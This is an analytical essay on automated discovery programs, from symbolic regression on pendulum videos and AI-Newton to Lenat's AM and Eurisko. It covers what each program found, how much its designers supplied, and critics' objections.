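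The same models also worked on the real data behind these problems. On the 46 problems whose formula no model could recall, GPT-6 beat the best published formula on new data 59 per cent of the time. But a formula that predicts well can still get the science wrong. In nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

In all of these tests, someone other than the program had chosen the variables. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, calls identifying the *state variables* "the main core problem". State variables are the quantities that together describe a system completely at one moment, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum.

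### Conserved quantities from a pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, let the user choose the input variables but tried to automate the choice of what to look for in them. They filmed weights on springs and swinging pendulums and used motion-tracking software to extract positions, from which they calculated velocities and accelerations. Their program then looked for combinations of these quantities that obey a law, such as the total energy, which stays the same as a pendulum swings.

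Constant quantities are easy to find, but most are useless. For example, sin²(*x*) + cos²(*x*) is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a candidate to predict how one variable changes relative to another. For a weight on a spring with position *x* and velocity *v*, one candidate is *v*² + *kx*². If it is constant, small changes d*x* and d*v* must satisfy 2*v* d*v* + 2*kx* d*x* = 0, so d*x*/d*v* must equal −*v*/(*kx*), which the program can check against the measurements. The expression 4.56 + 1/(100 + *x*²) is also nearly constant, but it fails the check because it doesn't contain *v* and so implies that d*x*/d*v* is zero.

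For each system, the program printed about ten equations, and the researchers picked the final one by hand. The program took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores to find the energy law for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. Seeding the search with terms from simpler systems reduced this to seven to eight hours.

The data columns largely determined the kind of law the program found. From positions alone, it found that a pendulum moves in a circle. It found energy laws when it also had velocities, and Newton's second law when it had accelerations. The list of allowed operations also affected the results. Without sine and cosine, the program approximated the cosine in the pendulum's energy with a polynomial.

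Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer objected to the claim that the program worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, showed that the scoring rule could not work as printed for systems with more than two variables. For a candidate *f* and two of the variables, *x* and *y*, the rule calculates

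- *A* = ∂*f*/∂*y* + (∂*f*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*y*)
- *B* = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (∂*f*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*)

and compares *A*/*B* with the measured d*x*/d*y*. But *B* multiplied by d*x*/d*y* is always *A*, so the two agree for any *f* at all, and every formula gets a perfect score.

Since the program did find real laws, Hillar and Sommer conclude that it must have used a different rule. The most likely rule requires *v*(∂*f*/∂*x*) + *a*(∂*f*/∂*v*) = 0 for a position *x*, its velocity *v* and its acceleration *a*. They point out that this equation follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, so the score already contained physics.

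They are right about the printed formula. The strength of their second point depends on the system. For a single weight on a spring, the condition requires only that *f* doesn't change over time, which defines a conserved quantity and contains no mechanics. With several moving weights the condition is stricter, because the terms for one weight must cancel on their own. Energy passes this test because each weight obeys Newton's second law, but other conserved quantities may not pass. The objection is therefore strongest for the complex systems that made the result famous. Hillar and Sommer first published it in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal.

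### Counting the variables in a video

Lipson's group at Columbia University later worked on having a program find the variables itself. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each of 128 × 128 pixels.

A neural network first learns to predict the next two frames from the previous two, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. In between, the network has to compress the frames into a much shorter list of numbers, 64 in one version. This is still more than it takes to describe the physical system, so the program estimates how many of the numbers are independent by counting how many lists from other moments lie near a given list. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many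 neighbours if the lists lie along a curve, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and sixteen times as many if they fill a space of four dimensions. A second network then compresses the 64 numbers to the estimated number of variables.

The program correctly estimated four variables for a rigid double pendulum, which has two angles and two angular velocities, and six for a version with an elastic arm. Chen and colleagues claim to use no prior knowledge of the physics, but they rounded the estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That pairing is a fact about mechanics, and a biologist filming cells could not rely on it. Nobody knows the right number of variables for the lava lamp or the flame.

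Interpreting the variables is harder. Chen and colleagues trained another network to convert them into angles and speeds, using examples labelled with the true values. For the single pendulum, its errors were about 6 degrees in angle and 43 degrees per second in angular velocity. Variables from a simpler compression method gave errors about three times as large, so Chen's variables do contain the physics, though in a scrambled form. The team did not translate them into a form people can read, leaving that for later work. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), makes the variables change smoothly over time, so they are easier to analyse, but does not name them.

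### A program that defines mass

AI-Newton, from Peking University, works with symbols instead of neural variables. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and added random errors to the data. The program starts with only positions, distances, lengths and time.

In each trial, the program picks an experiment and a few concepts, then searches for a combination of them that stays constant or equals zero. It can store any such combination as a new concept for later trials. It defines velocity as the rate of change of position, and the mass of a ball by hanging the ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretches.

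The program can also repair a law that fails. It finds that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically, then that it doesn't when a spring is involved. It looks for a simple term to add and finds the energy stored in the spring. Two more terms, for gravity near the Earth and gravity between celestial bodies, complete the law of conservation of energy. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law.

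Fang and colleagues also claim that the program had no prior physical knowledge. But they supplied a good deal:

- the division of the world into balls, springs and slopes, and what can be measured on each
- the geometry of each experiment, such as which spring is attached to which ball
- the operations, including rates of change, and simple templates for equations
- the idea of an intrinsic property, measured in one standard experiment
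- the two permitted kinds of general law, stating that something is constant or that it is zero

One of AI-Newton's operations takes the gradient of an energy, meaning the direction and rate of its steepest increase. On a slope, the operation automatically removes the part of the gradient that points into the surface, so it turns the formula for a ball's gravitational energy directly into the force along the slope. AI-Newton therefore has built in the fact that a smooth slope pushes only at right angles to its surface, which a physics student has to learn.

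### Is its mass a new term?

AI-Newton's definition of mass is easy to follow for anyone who has hung a weight from a spring. When a later experiment involves a ball, the program looks up the ball's mass from the spring experiment and uses it there, and the same quantity appears in its laws for collisions, slopes and orbits. People need a separately trained translator to read the variables from Chen and colleagues' videos, and those variables don't transfer, since the four numbers for one pendulum have no counterpart in the six for another.

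AI-Newton can also define mass in a second way, from how fast a ball bobs on a spring. The first definition measures how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, and the second measures how strongly the ball resists being accelerated. The program finds that the two always agree and deletes one as redundant. Einstein took the same agreement as a starting point for general relativity. AI-Newton has no way to investigate why two different measurements should give the same number.

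### Verdict

Schmidt and Lipson's program rediscovered known laws. Language models have reached the second step, because some of their formulas predict real data better than any published formula, though someone must still check that each one makes physical sense. Chen and colleagues' program chooses its own variables, but those variables won't reach the third step until someone can use them outside the system they came from.

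AI-Newton reaches the third step. It does so more convincingly than BACON because it reuses its terms, although physicists already had the important ones. It does not reach the fourth step. All its concepts are formulas built from positions, lengths and times, and Fang and colleagues say that inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics are hard to express in that form.

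## How did AM get from sets to prime numbers?

The programs in the last two sections all start from data, but AM starts with nothing to explain. Douglas Lenat wrote it at Stanford University in 1975 to model how mathematicians make up concepts and guess how they are related. It has no target and no test for whether it has finished. His doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes how the program went from elementary ideas about sets to arithmetic, prime numbers and the conjecture that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. A run took about an hour of computer time.

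### Concepts, rules and an agenda

AM begins with 115 concepts, such as Set, List, Set-union and Equal. It stores each one as a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and conjectures about it. One slot, called Worth, holds a number from 0 to 1000 that estimates how interesting the concept is. Most slots are blank at first, and everything AM does is an attempt to fill or check one of them. AM starts with no concept of number and cannot prove anything.

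What AM knows about doing mathematics is in its heuristics, which Lenat wrote as if-then rules. He gives their number as 250 in the text of the thesis and lists 242 in an appendix. A rule can fill in a slot, create a concept or propose a task for later. Four of them amount to this:

- To find examples of an operation, run it on randomly chosen things of the kind it accepts.
- If a relation hardly ever holds, look for a less strict version of it.
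- If an operation takes two things of the same kind, define a new operation that uses one thing twice.
- If an operation sometimes gives an extreme result, define the class of things that produce that result.

AM keeps proposed tasks on an agenda and always does the one with the highest priority. Each rule that proposes a task attaches a reason, with a rating from 0 to 1000. Suppose there are four reasons to check the examples of primes, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. AM squares the ratings, adds them, takes the square root and divides by 1000, which gives 0.648. It then adds 0.2 × 100 for the worth of the action (checking), 0.3 × 700 for the slot (examples) and 0.5 × 800 for the concept (primes), which makes 630. Multiplying 0.648 by 630 gives the priority, 408, which also determines how much computer time the task gets, here about 41 seconds. Lenat describes the formula as a first guess that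 he never had to change. The reasons are fixed English phrases, and AM can only check whether two of them are identical.

### From Equal to Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat printed a list of 256 tasks from what he considered perhaps AM's best run. These are the tasks that led to prime numbers, with his own contributions as the user in a separate column.

| Task | What AM did | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
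| 41–42 | Found very few examples of Equal, and generalised it to Same-size | |
| 44 | Applied Canonize to Same-size and Equal, and defined bags of T's | Renamed them Numbers |
| 45–47 | Restricted the joining of bags to Numbers | Renamed it Add2 |
| 57 | Defined an operation that joins copies of a bag | Renamed it TIMES |
| 90 | Inverted TIMES, to list the factorisations of a number | |
| 142 | Looked for a faster way to compute the inverse | Supplied the algorithm |
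| 144 | Merged a number's factorisations into one set | Renamed it Divisors |
| 146 | Looked for a faster way to compute Divisors | Supplied the algorithm |
| 149–155 | Defined the numbers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 divisors | |
| 161 | Conjectured that *x* has two divisors exactly when *x*² has three | |
| 177–181 | Found that every number has exactly one factorisation into primes | Named the conjecture unique factorisation |
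| 194–198 | Found that even numbers are always sums of primes | Named the conjecture Goldbach's |

AM's move from sets to numbers began when it looked for examples of Equal by comparing things picked at random and found hardly any. Because Equal held so rarely, AM looked for looser versions of it. Lenat illustrates the rule behind this step with a case in which 2 of 244 pairs of lists are equal. One looser version was Same-size, which holds when two lists have the same number of elements. Another compares only their first elements.

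Lenat supplied AM with an operation called Canonize. It takes a strict relation and a looser one, and looks for a way to rewrite things so that the strict relation holds between the rewritten versions whenever the looser one holds between the originals. For Equal and Same-size, the solution is to replace every element with the same symbol, T, so the different lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). The rewritten lists are *bags*, which are like sets but can contain the same thing several times, and the bag (T T T) is AM's version of the number 3.

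AM then derived arithmetic from operations on bags. Joining two bags of T's added them, and removing one T subtracted 1. To multiply, AM replaced each T in one bag with a copy of the other bag, so (T T T) and (T T) gave six T's. It later rediscovered multiplication in other ways, including repeated addition, and these coincidences raised the concept's Worth.

AM also found that the product of three numbers is the same whichever two it multiplies first. It therefore merged the two versions into one operation that accepts a bag of numbers. That made the inverse much more useful, because it lists every factorisation instead of only those with two factors. For 12 it gives (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3).

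AM reached primes through the rule about extreme results. The smallest sets of divisors are extreme, so AM defined the numbers that have them. It found no numbers with zero divisors, and only 1 had one. The numbers it found with three divisors were all squares of numbers with two. In another run, from which Lenat printed an excerpt, this pattern raised the rating of the numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then named them "Primes", a class AM had called Divisors-of-Inverse-of-Doubleton.

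AM conjectured unique factorisation after looking only at factorisations into primes and finding that each number it tried, apart from 0 and 1, had exactly one. In the excerpt, the evidence was 17 numbers, and AM changed the conjecture to exclude 0 and 1.

AM treated sums in the same way and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It called the conjecture "cute but useless". This apparent good taste came from a rule. When AM defined a concept from the extreme results of an operation, the rule added a note that conjectures connecting the two were likely to be useful. Primes came from divisors, so a conjecture about multiplying them scored well, but one about adding them did not.

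In the list of 256 tasks, the conjecture labeled as Goldbach's is weaker than the actual Goldbach conjecture. As printed, it requires only that an even number be the sum of a bag of primes of any size, which is true of every even number above 0 because each is a sum of 2s. A footnote suggests that Lenat's summary left out the word "pair", but a reader who recognizes Goldbach's name is unlikely to notice the difference.

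### What Lenat supplied

Lenat writes that AM received no help in its best run, but his list of tasks shows that he gave it algorithms for square roots, for the inverse of multiplication and for divisors. These were meant to be faster ways to compute things AM had already defined, and if they were, the help was minor.

The printed definition of divisors, however, does not give the printed results. AM's inverse of multiplication leaves out 1s, so merging the factorisations of 12 gives 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, without 1. By that definition, a prime has one divisor, and the numbers with two are the squares of primes. The listed results are correct only if 1 is added as a divisor, and the printed steps do not add it. Perhaps the algorithm that Lenat supplied three tasks earlier included 1, or perhaps his summary simplifies the definition.

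Lenat's larger contribution is the rules. He explains that one can collect heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, and gives prime numbers as an example. Anyone who already has divisors can reach primes by looking at extreme cases, so "look at extreme cases" goes into the collection. AM's most famous discovery thus used a rule that Lenat justified by asking how somebody might make that discovery. He calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", but says he left out rules that could guide only one discovery. AM also used this rule to define disjoint sets, by applying it to pairs of sets with nothing in common.

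Lenat classed about 130 of AM's roughly 200 new concepts as acceptable, and about two dozen of those as significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers", such as an operation that checks whether two things are equal and inserts the answer, True or False, into a third. AM also made the false conjecture that if a product is a square, then so are its factors. For example, 16 is a square, but its factors 2 and 8 are not.

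### Changing the program

Lenat ran several experiments to find out what AM's success depended on. He first set the Worth of all 115 starting concepts, originally between 100 and 600, to 200. AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long because it wandered between bursts of productive work. When he kept every Worth at 200 throughout the run, even for new concepts, the delays grew over time because AM could no longer record that a concept had turned out to be interesting.

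Next he weakened the agenda. When AM chose at random among the top 20 tasks, each discovery again took about three times as much computer time. When it alternated between the top task and a random one, its rate of discovery fell by less than half. In the harshest version, AM started with every Worth at 200, kept every proposed task, however bad, and chose among them at random. This slowed it at least a hundredfold. The exact order of the good tasks therefore mattered little, but AM needed some way to avoid the bad ones.

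AM's route from sets to arithmetic was narrow and began with Equal, one of the concepts Lenat had given it. When he removed Equal, AM had nothing to generalise into Same-size. It never rediscovered Equal or reached numbers, and it spent the run on minor variations of lists and sets. When he added the Cartesian product, which pairs each member of one set with each member of another, AM found multiplication sooner and spent longer on it. Lenat concluded that "AM may really be more specialized than expected".

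The best evidence that the rules are general comes from plane geometry. Lenat added points, lines, angles and triangles, along with definitions of when two of each are equal, but no new rules. AM arrived at congruent and similar triangles. It also kept returning to a relation with no common name, between two triangles that share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. Here again, AM was loosening an equality that Lenat had supplied. It also formulated new conjectures, and Lenat judged it almost as productive in geometry as in its original subject. But he thought it was bound to propose implausible conjectures too, because it had no equivalent of a diagram.

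All these results are Lenat's observations of his own program, mostly without exact figures. He never ran the experiment most relevant to his thesis, removing rules to see which discoveries disappear. He expected to learn little from it, since he had added some rules to fix particular problems and AM had never used others. *Results* (1978), his revision of the same chapter for a book, leaves out the discussion of this experiment.

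### Do the published rules explain the output?

In a case study of research methods, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) argue that the published account of AM doesn't explain how the program got its results, and they call its techniques "somewhat obscure". They also complain more broadly that large, impressive programs with no clear theory behind them give other researchers nothing to build on.

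Lenat had already answered a similar criticism, apparently a draft of theirs. In a point-by-point reply, Lenat (1982) insisted that the agenda worked as he had described it, but conceded that the code contained about 150 rules, not 243, and that some of them were very big. What the thesis presented as three rules could be one block of code. He also agreed that the obscure parts were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". AM had begun as a thesis on programs that write programs, and he now attributed much of its power to writing and testing tiny LISP programs.

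This concession matters because the thesis had credited AM's success to small, general rules that anyone could read. If much of the work happened inside large blocks of code, readers could not learn from the rules how AM reached its results.

Lenat and Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, they argue that AM succeeded because short LISP functions and elementary mathematics are closely matched, so a small change to a mathematically meaningful function is quite likely to produce another meaningful one.

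A definition of equality for lists shows the idea. In ordinary words instead of LISP, it has two clauses:

1. If *x* or *y* is a single symbol or an empty list, they are equal only if they are identical.
2. Otherwise, they are equal if their first elements are equal *and* the rest of *x* equals the rest of *y*.

If the condition about first elements is deleted, the function strips one element at a time from both lists and checks that they run out together. It therefore tests whether two lists have the same length: (a b) and (x y) pass, while (a b) and (x y z) fail. If the other condition is deleted instead, the function compares only first elements. AM found these two looser relations when it generalised Equal.

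Changing *and* to *or* gave a useless concept, in which two lists of symbols pass if they have the same length or the same symbol in any one position. The other two edits gave sensible relations, and one of them led to numbers. Few programs would still work so often after random edits. Lenat and Brown use this to explain why the same method was so hard to apply to heuristics, which Lenat tried next in his program Eurisko. A heuristic takes much more code than a mathematical concept, so a small change is more likely to break it.

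On this account, the programming language contained some of the mathematics before AM started. In the scale's terms, Lenat supplied a representation in which useful concepts were close together.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, points out in *Lenat's AM program* (1987), a message to an AI mailing list, that Lenat had by then offered three explanations for AM's successes and failures. Lenat first emphasised heuristics, then the fit with LISP, and finally the need for a great deal of common-sense knowledge. Nobody had tested these explanations rigorously. Dietterich's own hypothesis was that AM's ways of making concepts, such as restricting, combining and inverting operations, generate a space so full of interesting mathematics that neither clever rules nor LISP matters much.

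Dietterich had some evidence. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had applied a set of such operators by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, squares, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, without ever editing the inside of a definition. AM's trace also supports Dietterich in part. AM reached Same-size by editing a definition, and it could not have reached numbers without Same-size, but almost every later step restricts, combines or inverts something that AM already had. But AM's performance collapsed when it picked tasks at random, which suggests that brute force might have been a very slow way to go much further.

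### The step AM could not repeat

Kenneth Haase, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined AM's one big change of subject, from bags to numbers, while rebuilding Lenat's programs as a new one called Cyrano. Haase (1986) argues in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program must be able to feed the concepts it makes back into the process that made them. If the process cannot handle the new concepts, progress stops at that level. Haase (1987) calls this requirement *closure* in a second paper with the same main title.

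Most of AM's rules can be applied again to the concepts they produce. For example, if some but not most members of one class also belong to another, AM defines a class of those that belong to both, and it can then apply the same rule to the new class. Canonize is an exception: AM used it only once, to get from bags to numbers, and Haase explains that it could not have worked a second time.

Same-size divides all lists into groups, such as all lists with three elements. A mathematician would treat each group as a number. Canonize produced only a sample list from each group, such as (T T T), and nothing in the program connected the sample with its group. Lenat made that connection for his readers when he called the samples Numbers.

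Canonize was also narrower in the code than in the thesis, which describes it as accepting any suitable pair of relations. According to Haase, the program recognised only a handful of ways in which two lists can differ, such as the order of their elements or an extra element. A bag of identical T's has no structure of that kind left, so Canonize could do nothing with the concept it had just produced.

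This is a serious limitation, because mathematicians often create new concepts by treating different things as the same. If 3 o'clock and 15 o'clock count as the same, ordinary arithmetic becomes clock arithmetic. If the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as the same because their ratios are equal, pairs of whole numbers become fractions. AM singled out the numbers that have no whole square root, but Lenat says that it never came close to fractions.

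Haase designed Cyrano to treat the groups themselves as objects and to carry operations over to them. When lists turn into sizes, joining two lists turns into addition. He expected the program to reach clock arithmetic and fractions in the same way, but as of 1987 it had not. His explanation of why Canonize stopped is convincing, but closure had not yet been shown to take a program further.

Closure only partly explains why AM became less productive. AM kept applying its other rules to numbers for about 200 more tasks. Lenat blamed the heuristics, because those suited to sets worked poorly for numbers and AM could not write good new ones. The two explanations are compatible, since closure concerns the concepts AM could form and the heuristics concern how well it chose among them.

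### What the recovered code could settle

For more than forty years, outsiders had to argue about AM from descriptions because no copy of the program was in public circulation, although Lenat had meant it to be available. On page 337 of his thesis, he lists its files and adds, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files". In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes searching for those file names in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, and finding them in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there had been password-protected while he was alive.

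AM's code has been found, but that does not yet provide a working copy of the 1976 program. White_Flame had not tried to run AM when announcing the find, although another programmer later got Eurisko running on a modern version of its original software with almost no changes. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the page that hosts the files, White_Flame notes that one of the main files is much newer than the others. The archive also has older versions of that file, and repeating the runs in the thesis may require one of them.

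A reader who knows LISP can now answer several of the questions above without running AM. The archive contains a copy of *AM's Heuristics*, the appendix that lists the rules, including a section on Canonize. The reader can compare it with the code to see which published rules were implemented and how much the code does that the rules leave out. The code should also show which lists Canonize could handle and how AM computed divisors.

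If the program runs, it could resolve a disagreement about how AM found primes. In Lenat's trace, AM reaches them through the numbers with two divisors, whereas in Haase's 1987 paper it first finds that some factorisations are pairs and then looks for the numbers they belong to. Researchers could also finally remove the rules one at a time. They could recover the choices Lenat made while he watched, such as which runs to keep, only if he left records of them.

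### Verdict

Nearly everything AM produced was a rediscovery, and Lenat says that it found no mathematics new to the world entirely on its own. One of the two possible exceptions he names is AM's interest in numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat worked out a theory of these numbers, then learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

The other applies Goldbach's conjecture to angles. The conjecture implies that two angles, each a prime number of degrees, can add up to within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees, since every angle is within a degree of an even number. Lenat also had to count 0 and 1 as primes to cover the smallest angles. He calls the result "esoteric at best", so it barely reaches the second step.

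AM reaches the third step. It defined Same-size and used it to get numbers, then used numbers to get multiplication, and multiplication to get factorisation and primes. BACON printed its new terms and stopped, whereas AM's later concepts depended on its earlier ones.

AM also comes closer to the fourth step than any program described so far, because it could not state a question about primes in a useful form until it had numbers. After finding unique factorisation, it made a small change to its own representation, from numbers as bags of T's to numbers as bags of primes, and this helped it find a pattern in the numbers with many divisors.

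But AM's numbers were still bags, and Lenat had supplied both the bags and the operation that selected which ones served as numbers. Haase estimates that multiplication was one step away from AM's starting concepts and divisors were five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Numbers guided AM's search through a space that its starting concepts already defined. AM therefore stops at the third step, with concepts that mathematicians had used for more than two thousand years.

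## Could Eurisko change its own vocabulary?

AM could not change its own heuristic rules, and Lenat blamed those rules when the program ran short of good ideas about numbers. In 1976 he conceived a successor, Eurisko, that would discover new heuristics the way AM had discovered new concepts. He began by letting AM-style heuristics work on one another. In *EURISKO* (1983), he recalls that "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic consisted of two blocks of LISP code, one for its conditions and one for its actions. Many blocks were more than a page long, so small changes usually broke them.

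Over the next six years Lenat split each rule's code into short pieces and stored each piece in a slot labelled with its purpose. Many rules ended by printing a message, for example, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the printing commands there. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce sensible rules, just as small changes to AM's short definitions had produced sensible concepts.

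Eurisko stores everything it works with as a *unit*, which is a record with slots, like a concept in AM. Each heuristic and each type of slot is a unit. For example, the unit for the slot IsA, which lists the classes a thing belongs to, records that its inverse is the slot Examples and that anything may have an IsA slot. The control loop is also made of units. Eurisko chooses a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic for the task, and reviews the outcome at each level before continuing. Since heuristics work on units, a heuristic can in principle edit any of this, including itself and the procedure that selects it.

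### One heuristic in slots

Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, prints the unit for the rule that took AM from Equal to Same-size by loosening a predicate (a test with a yes-or-no answer) that was rarely true. These are some of its slots, lightly reworded:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IF just finished a task dealing with | A predicate P |
| IF truly relevant | P is true less than 5 per cent as often as the average predicate |
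| IF resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 cells of memory |
| THEN add task to agenda | Find generalisations of P |
| THEN modify slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10 per cent and of its specialisations by 50 per cent; raise the Worth of its generalisations by 20 per cent |
| Good examples | Generalising set equality to same length |
| Bad examples | Generalising set equality to same first element |
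| Worth | 600 |

Other rules can now refer to a single part of this one, so they can change its time limit without touching its actions, or compare its good examples with its bad ones. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one slow heuristic that Eurisko applied to itself, producing a copy that also required plenty of processor time to be left. The copy's Worth rose, the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

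### Learning from a bad edit

In Lenat's best-known example, Eurisko set itself the task of generalising a heuristic called H12, because H12 had often been useful and another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a good record. One slot of H12 held a quick check of whether the rule might be relevant, made up of conditions joined by AND, and Eurisko replaced the AND with OR.

The new version, H12′, passed the quick check much more often, because OR is easier to satisfy. But it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before, so the change gained nothing. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented it:

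- Never replace AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the slot that holds the quick relevance check.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

These bans were much broader than one failure could justify, so Eurisko obeyed each one only with some probability and recorded how it performed. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the relevance check.

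The 1982 paper gives a similar account of a different rule, H13, in which Eurisko replaced AND with an operator that ignored the second condition, and the altered rule flooded the agenda with worthless tasks. The two accounts may describe separate episodes, but an outsider has no way to tell.

H13 also provided the closest thing to a controlled test of whether such lessons help. H13 recommends making specialised versions of anything that is only occasionally useful, and Eurisko applied H13 to H13. Lenat then restarted the program with the four new heuristics that Eurisko had rated most highly, including a ban on replacing AND in a condition, and repeated the task.

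| New heuristics derived from H13 | First run | With four learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked different but did exactly the same | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| Too specialised ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The second run took 75 tasks instead of 500, and 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. Eurisko had learned to waste less effort, but it had learned from this same task, so the rerun can't show whether the rules would help with a different one. Eurisko also found no more useful heuristics than before, and Lenat could remove harmful heuristics only by adding rules by hand.

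### The fleet contest

Eurisko is famous mainly for a war game, the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and trade-offs. Tactics hardly mattered, because fleet design decided most battles.

Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 units to Eurisko by hand, including weapons, types of damage and procedures for fighting a battle. He also gave it a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this general kind of fleet was best.

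Eurisko altered fleets, made them fight simulated battles and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner and tested them on records of earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others. The alterations were random at first, but the rules gradually came to guide them. The rules favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Energy guns proved useless against well-armoured ships, so their Worth fell from 500 to 100.

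The final fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. The second left Eurisko with 70 and the enemy with 11, and by the end of the fifth the enemy had none.

Eurisko found its strangest ship by accident, in a simulation where a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet and the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of its fleet, then looked for a design that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered without fighting after Lenat explained that, if his own fleet began to lose, he could leave only the tiny ship in the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and then start the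 battle again.

### Who won it?

Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, usually the morning after an overnight run. He removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and the program, and said neither could have won alone. According to him, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them.

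Lenat's other 1983 paper describes a case where it did not. Fighters in the game normally needed a carrier to bring them to the battle. Eurisko designed fighters that could get there on their own and then jettison the extra equipment. It found this tactic more or less by accident and, Lenat writes, did not properly appreciate it.

A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks even 40 per cent is too generous and that Eurisko was probably just a tool for tedious simulations. Simulating thousands of battles and keeping the winners may indeed produce odd fleets without any clever heuristics. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* puts the number of battles at about 10,000. But Lenat's first idea was the conventional fleet of large ships, so the simulations must have led him away from it.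 The missing experiment is a run of the same simulator with only random changes. Lenat did make this comparison in a simulation of biological evolution, where he saw almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress with heuristics, but his main account of the program gives no figures for it.

Even the basic numbers differ between papers. The 1982 paper reports 93 ships and roughly 500 hours of processor time, while the 1983 paper reports 96 ships and 1,300 hours. The 1,300 hours are a running total that probably includes preparation for the next contest, but that does not explain the different ship counts.

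The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet, made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. Many of its general heuristics still applied, including the rule of going almost, but not quite, to an extreme. The heuristics that carried over are better evidence of learning than the first win, because the old designs were mostly illegal or useless.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, not principles of naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat saw such loopholes as a reason to expect success, because people designed sensible fleets by analogy with real navies and left the odder parts of the search space unexplored.

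### Mathematics and chips

Eurisko did much less well in mathematics, which people had already explored thoroughly. It started from AM's ideas about sets, with 50 heuristics that Lenat, Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe had condensed from AM's published 243. It rediscovered much of what AM had found. In about 500 hours it examined some 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 rated as interesting on the program's own measures and also seemed interesting to the people who checked them. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot.

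Three of the new slots let a heuristic check for common disappointing results, such as a new function that always gives the same answer or returns its input. One new heuristic is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it. This is good advice, but AM had already looked for a faster inverse of multiplication, so one of Lenat's rules presumably covered the case. Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little to find there, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

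Eurisko also worked on three-dimensional computer chips, which stack layers of circuitry. Lenat began with a vocabulary of materials and electric fields. Familiar parts such as the silicon diode were short expressions in this vocabulary, and Eurisko quickly found them. James Gibbons, a chip expert at Stanford, decided that this level of description was too low, so the group changed the vocabulary to paths along which current can flow.

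Heuristics that favour symmetry soon led to a device with two pieces of metal around a central channel. Two regions that carry negative charge are connected when either piece is at high voltage, which computes OR. Two regions that carry positive charge are connected when either piece is at low voltage, which computes NAND, the opposite of AND. If one piece is high and the other low, both currents cross the same channel at right angles. The device does the work of two logic gates, and Lenat's group made it the basic building block of its designs. It was very small and fast but hard to manufacture.

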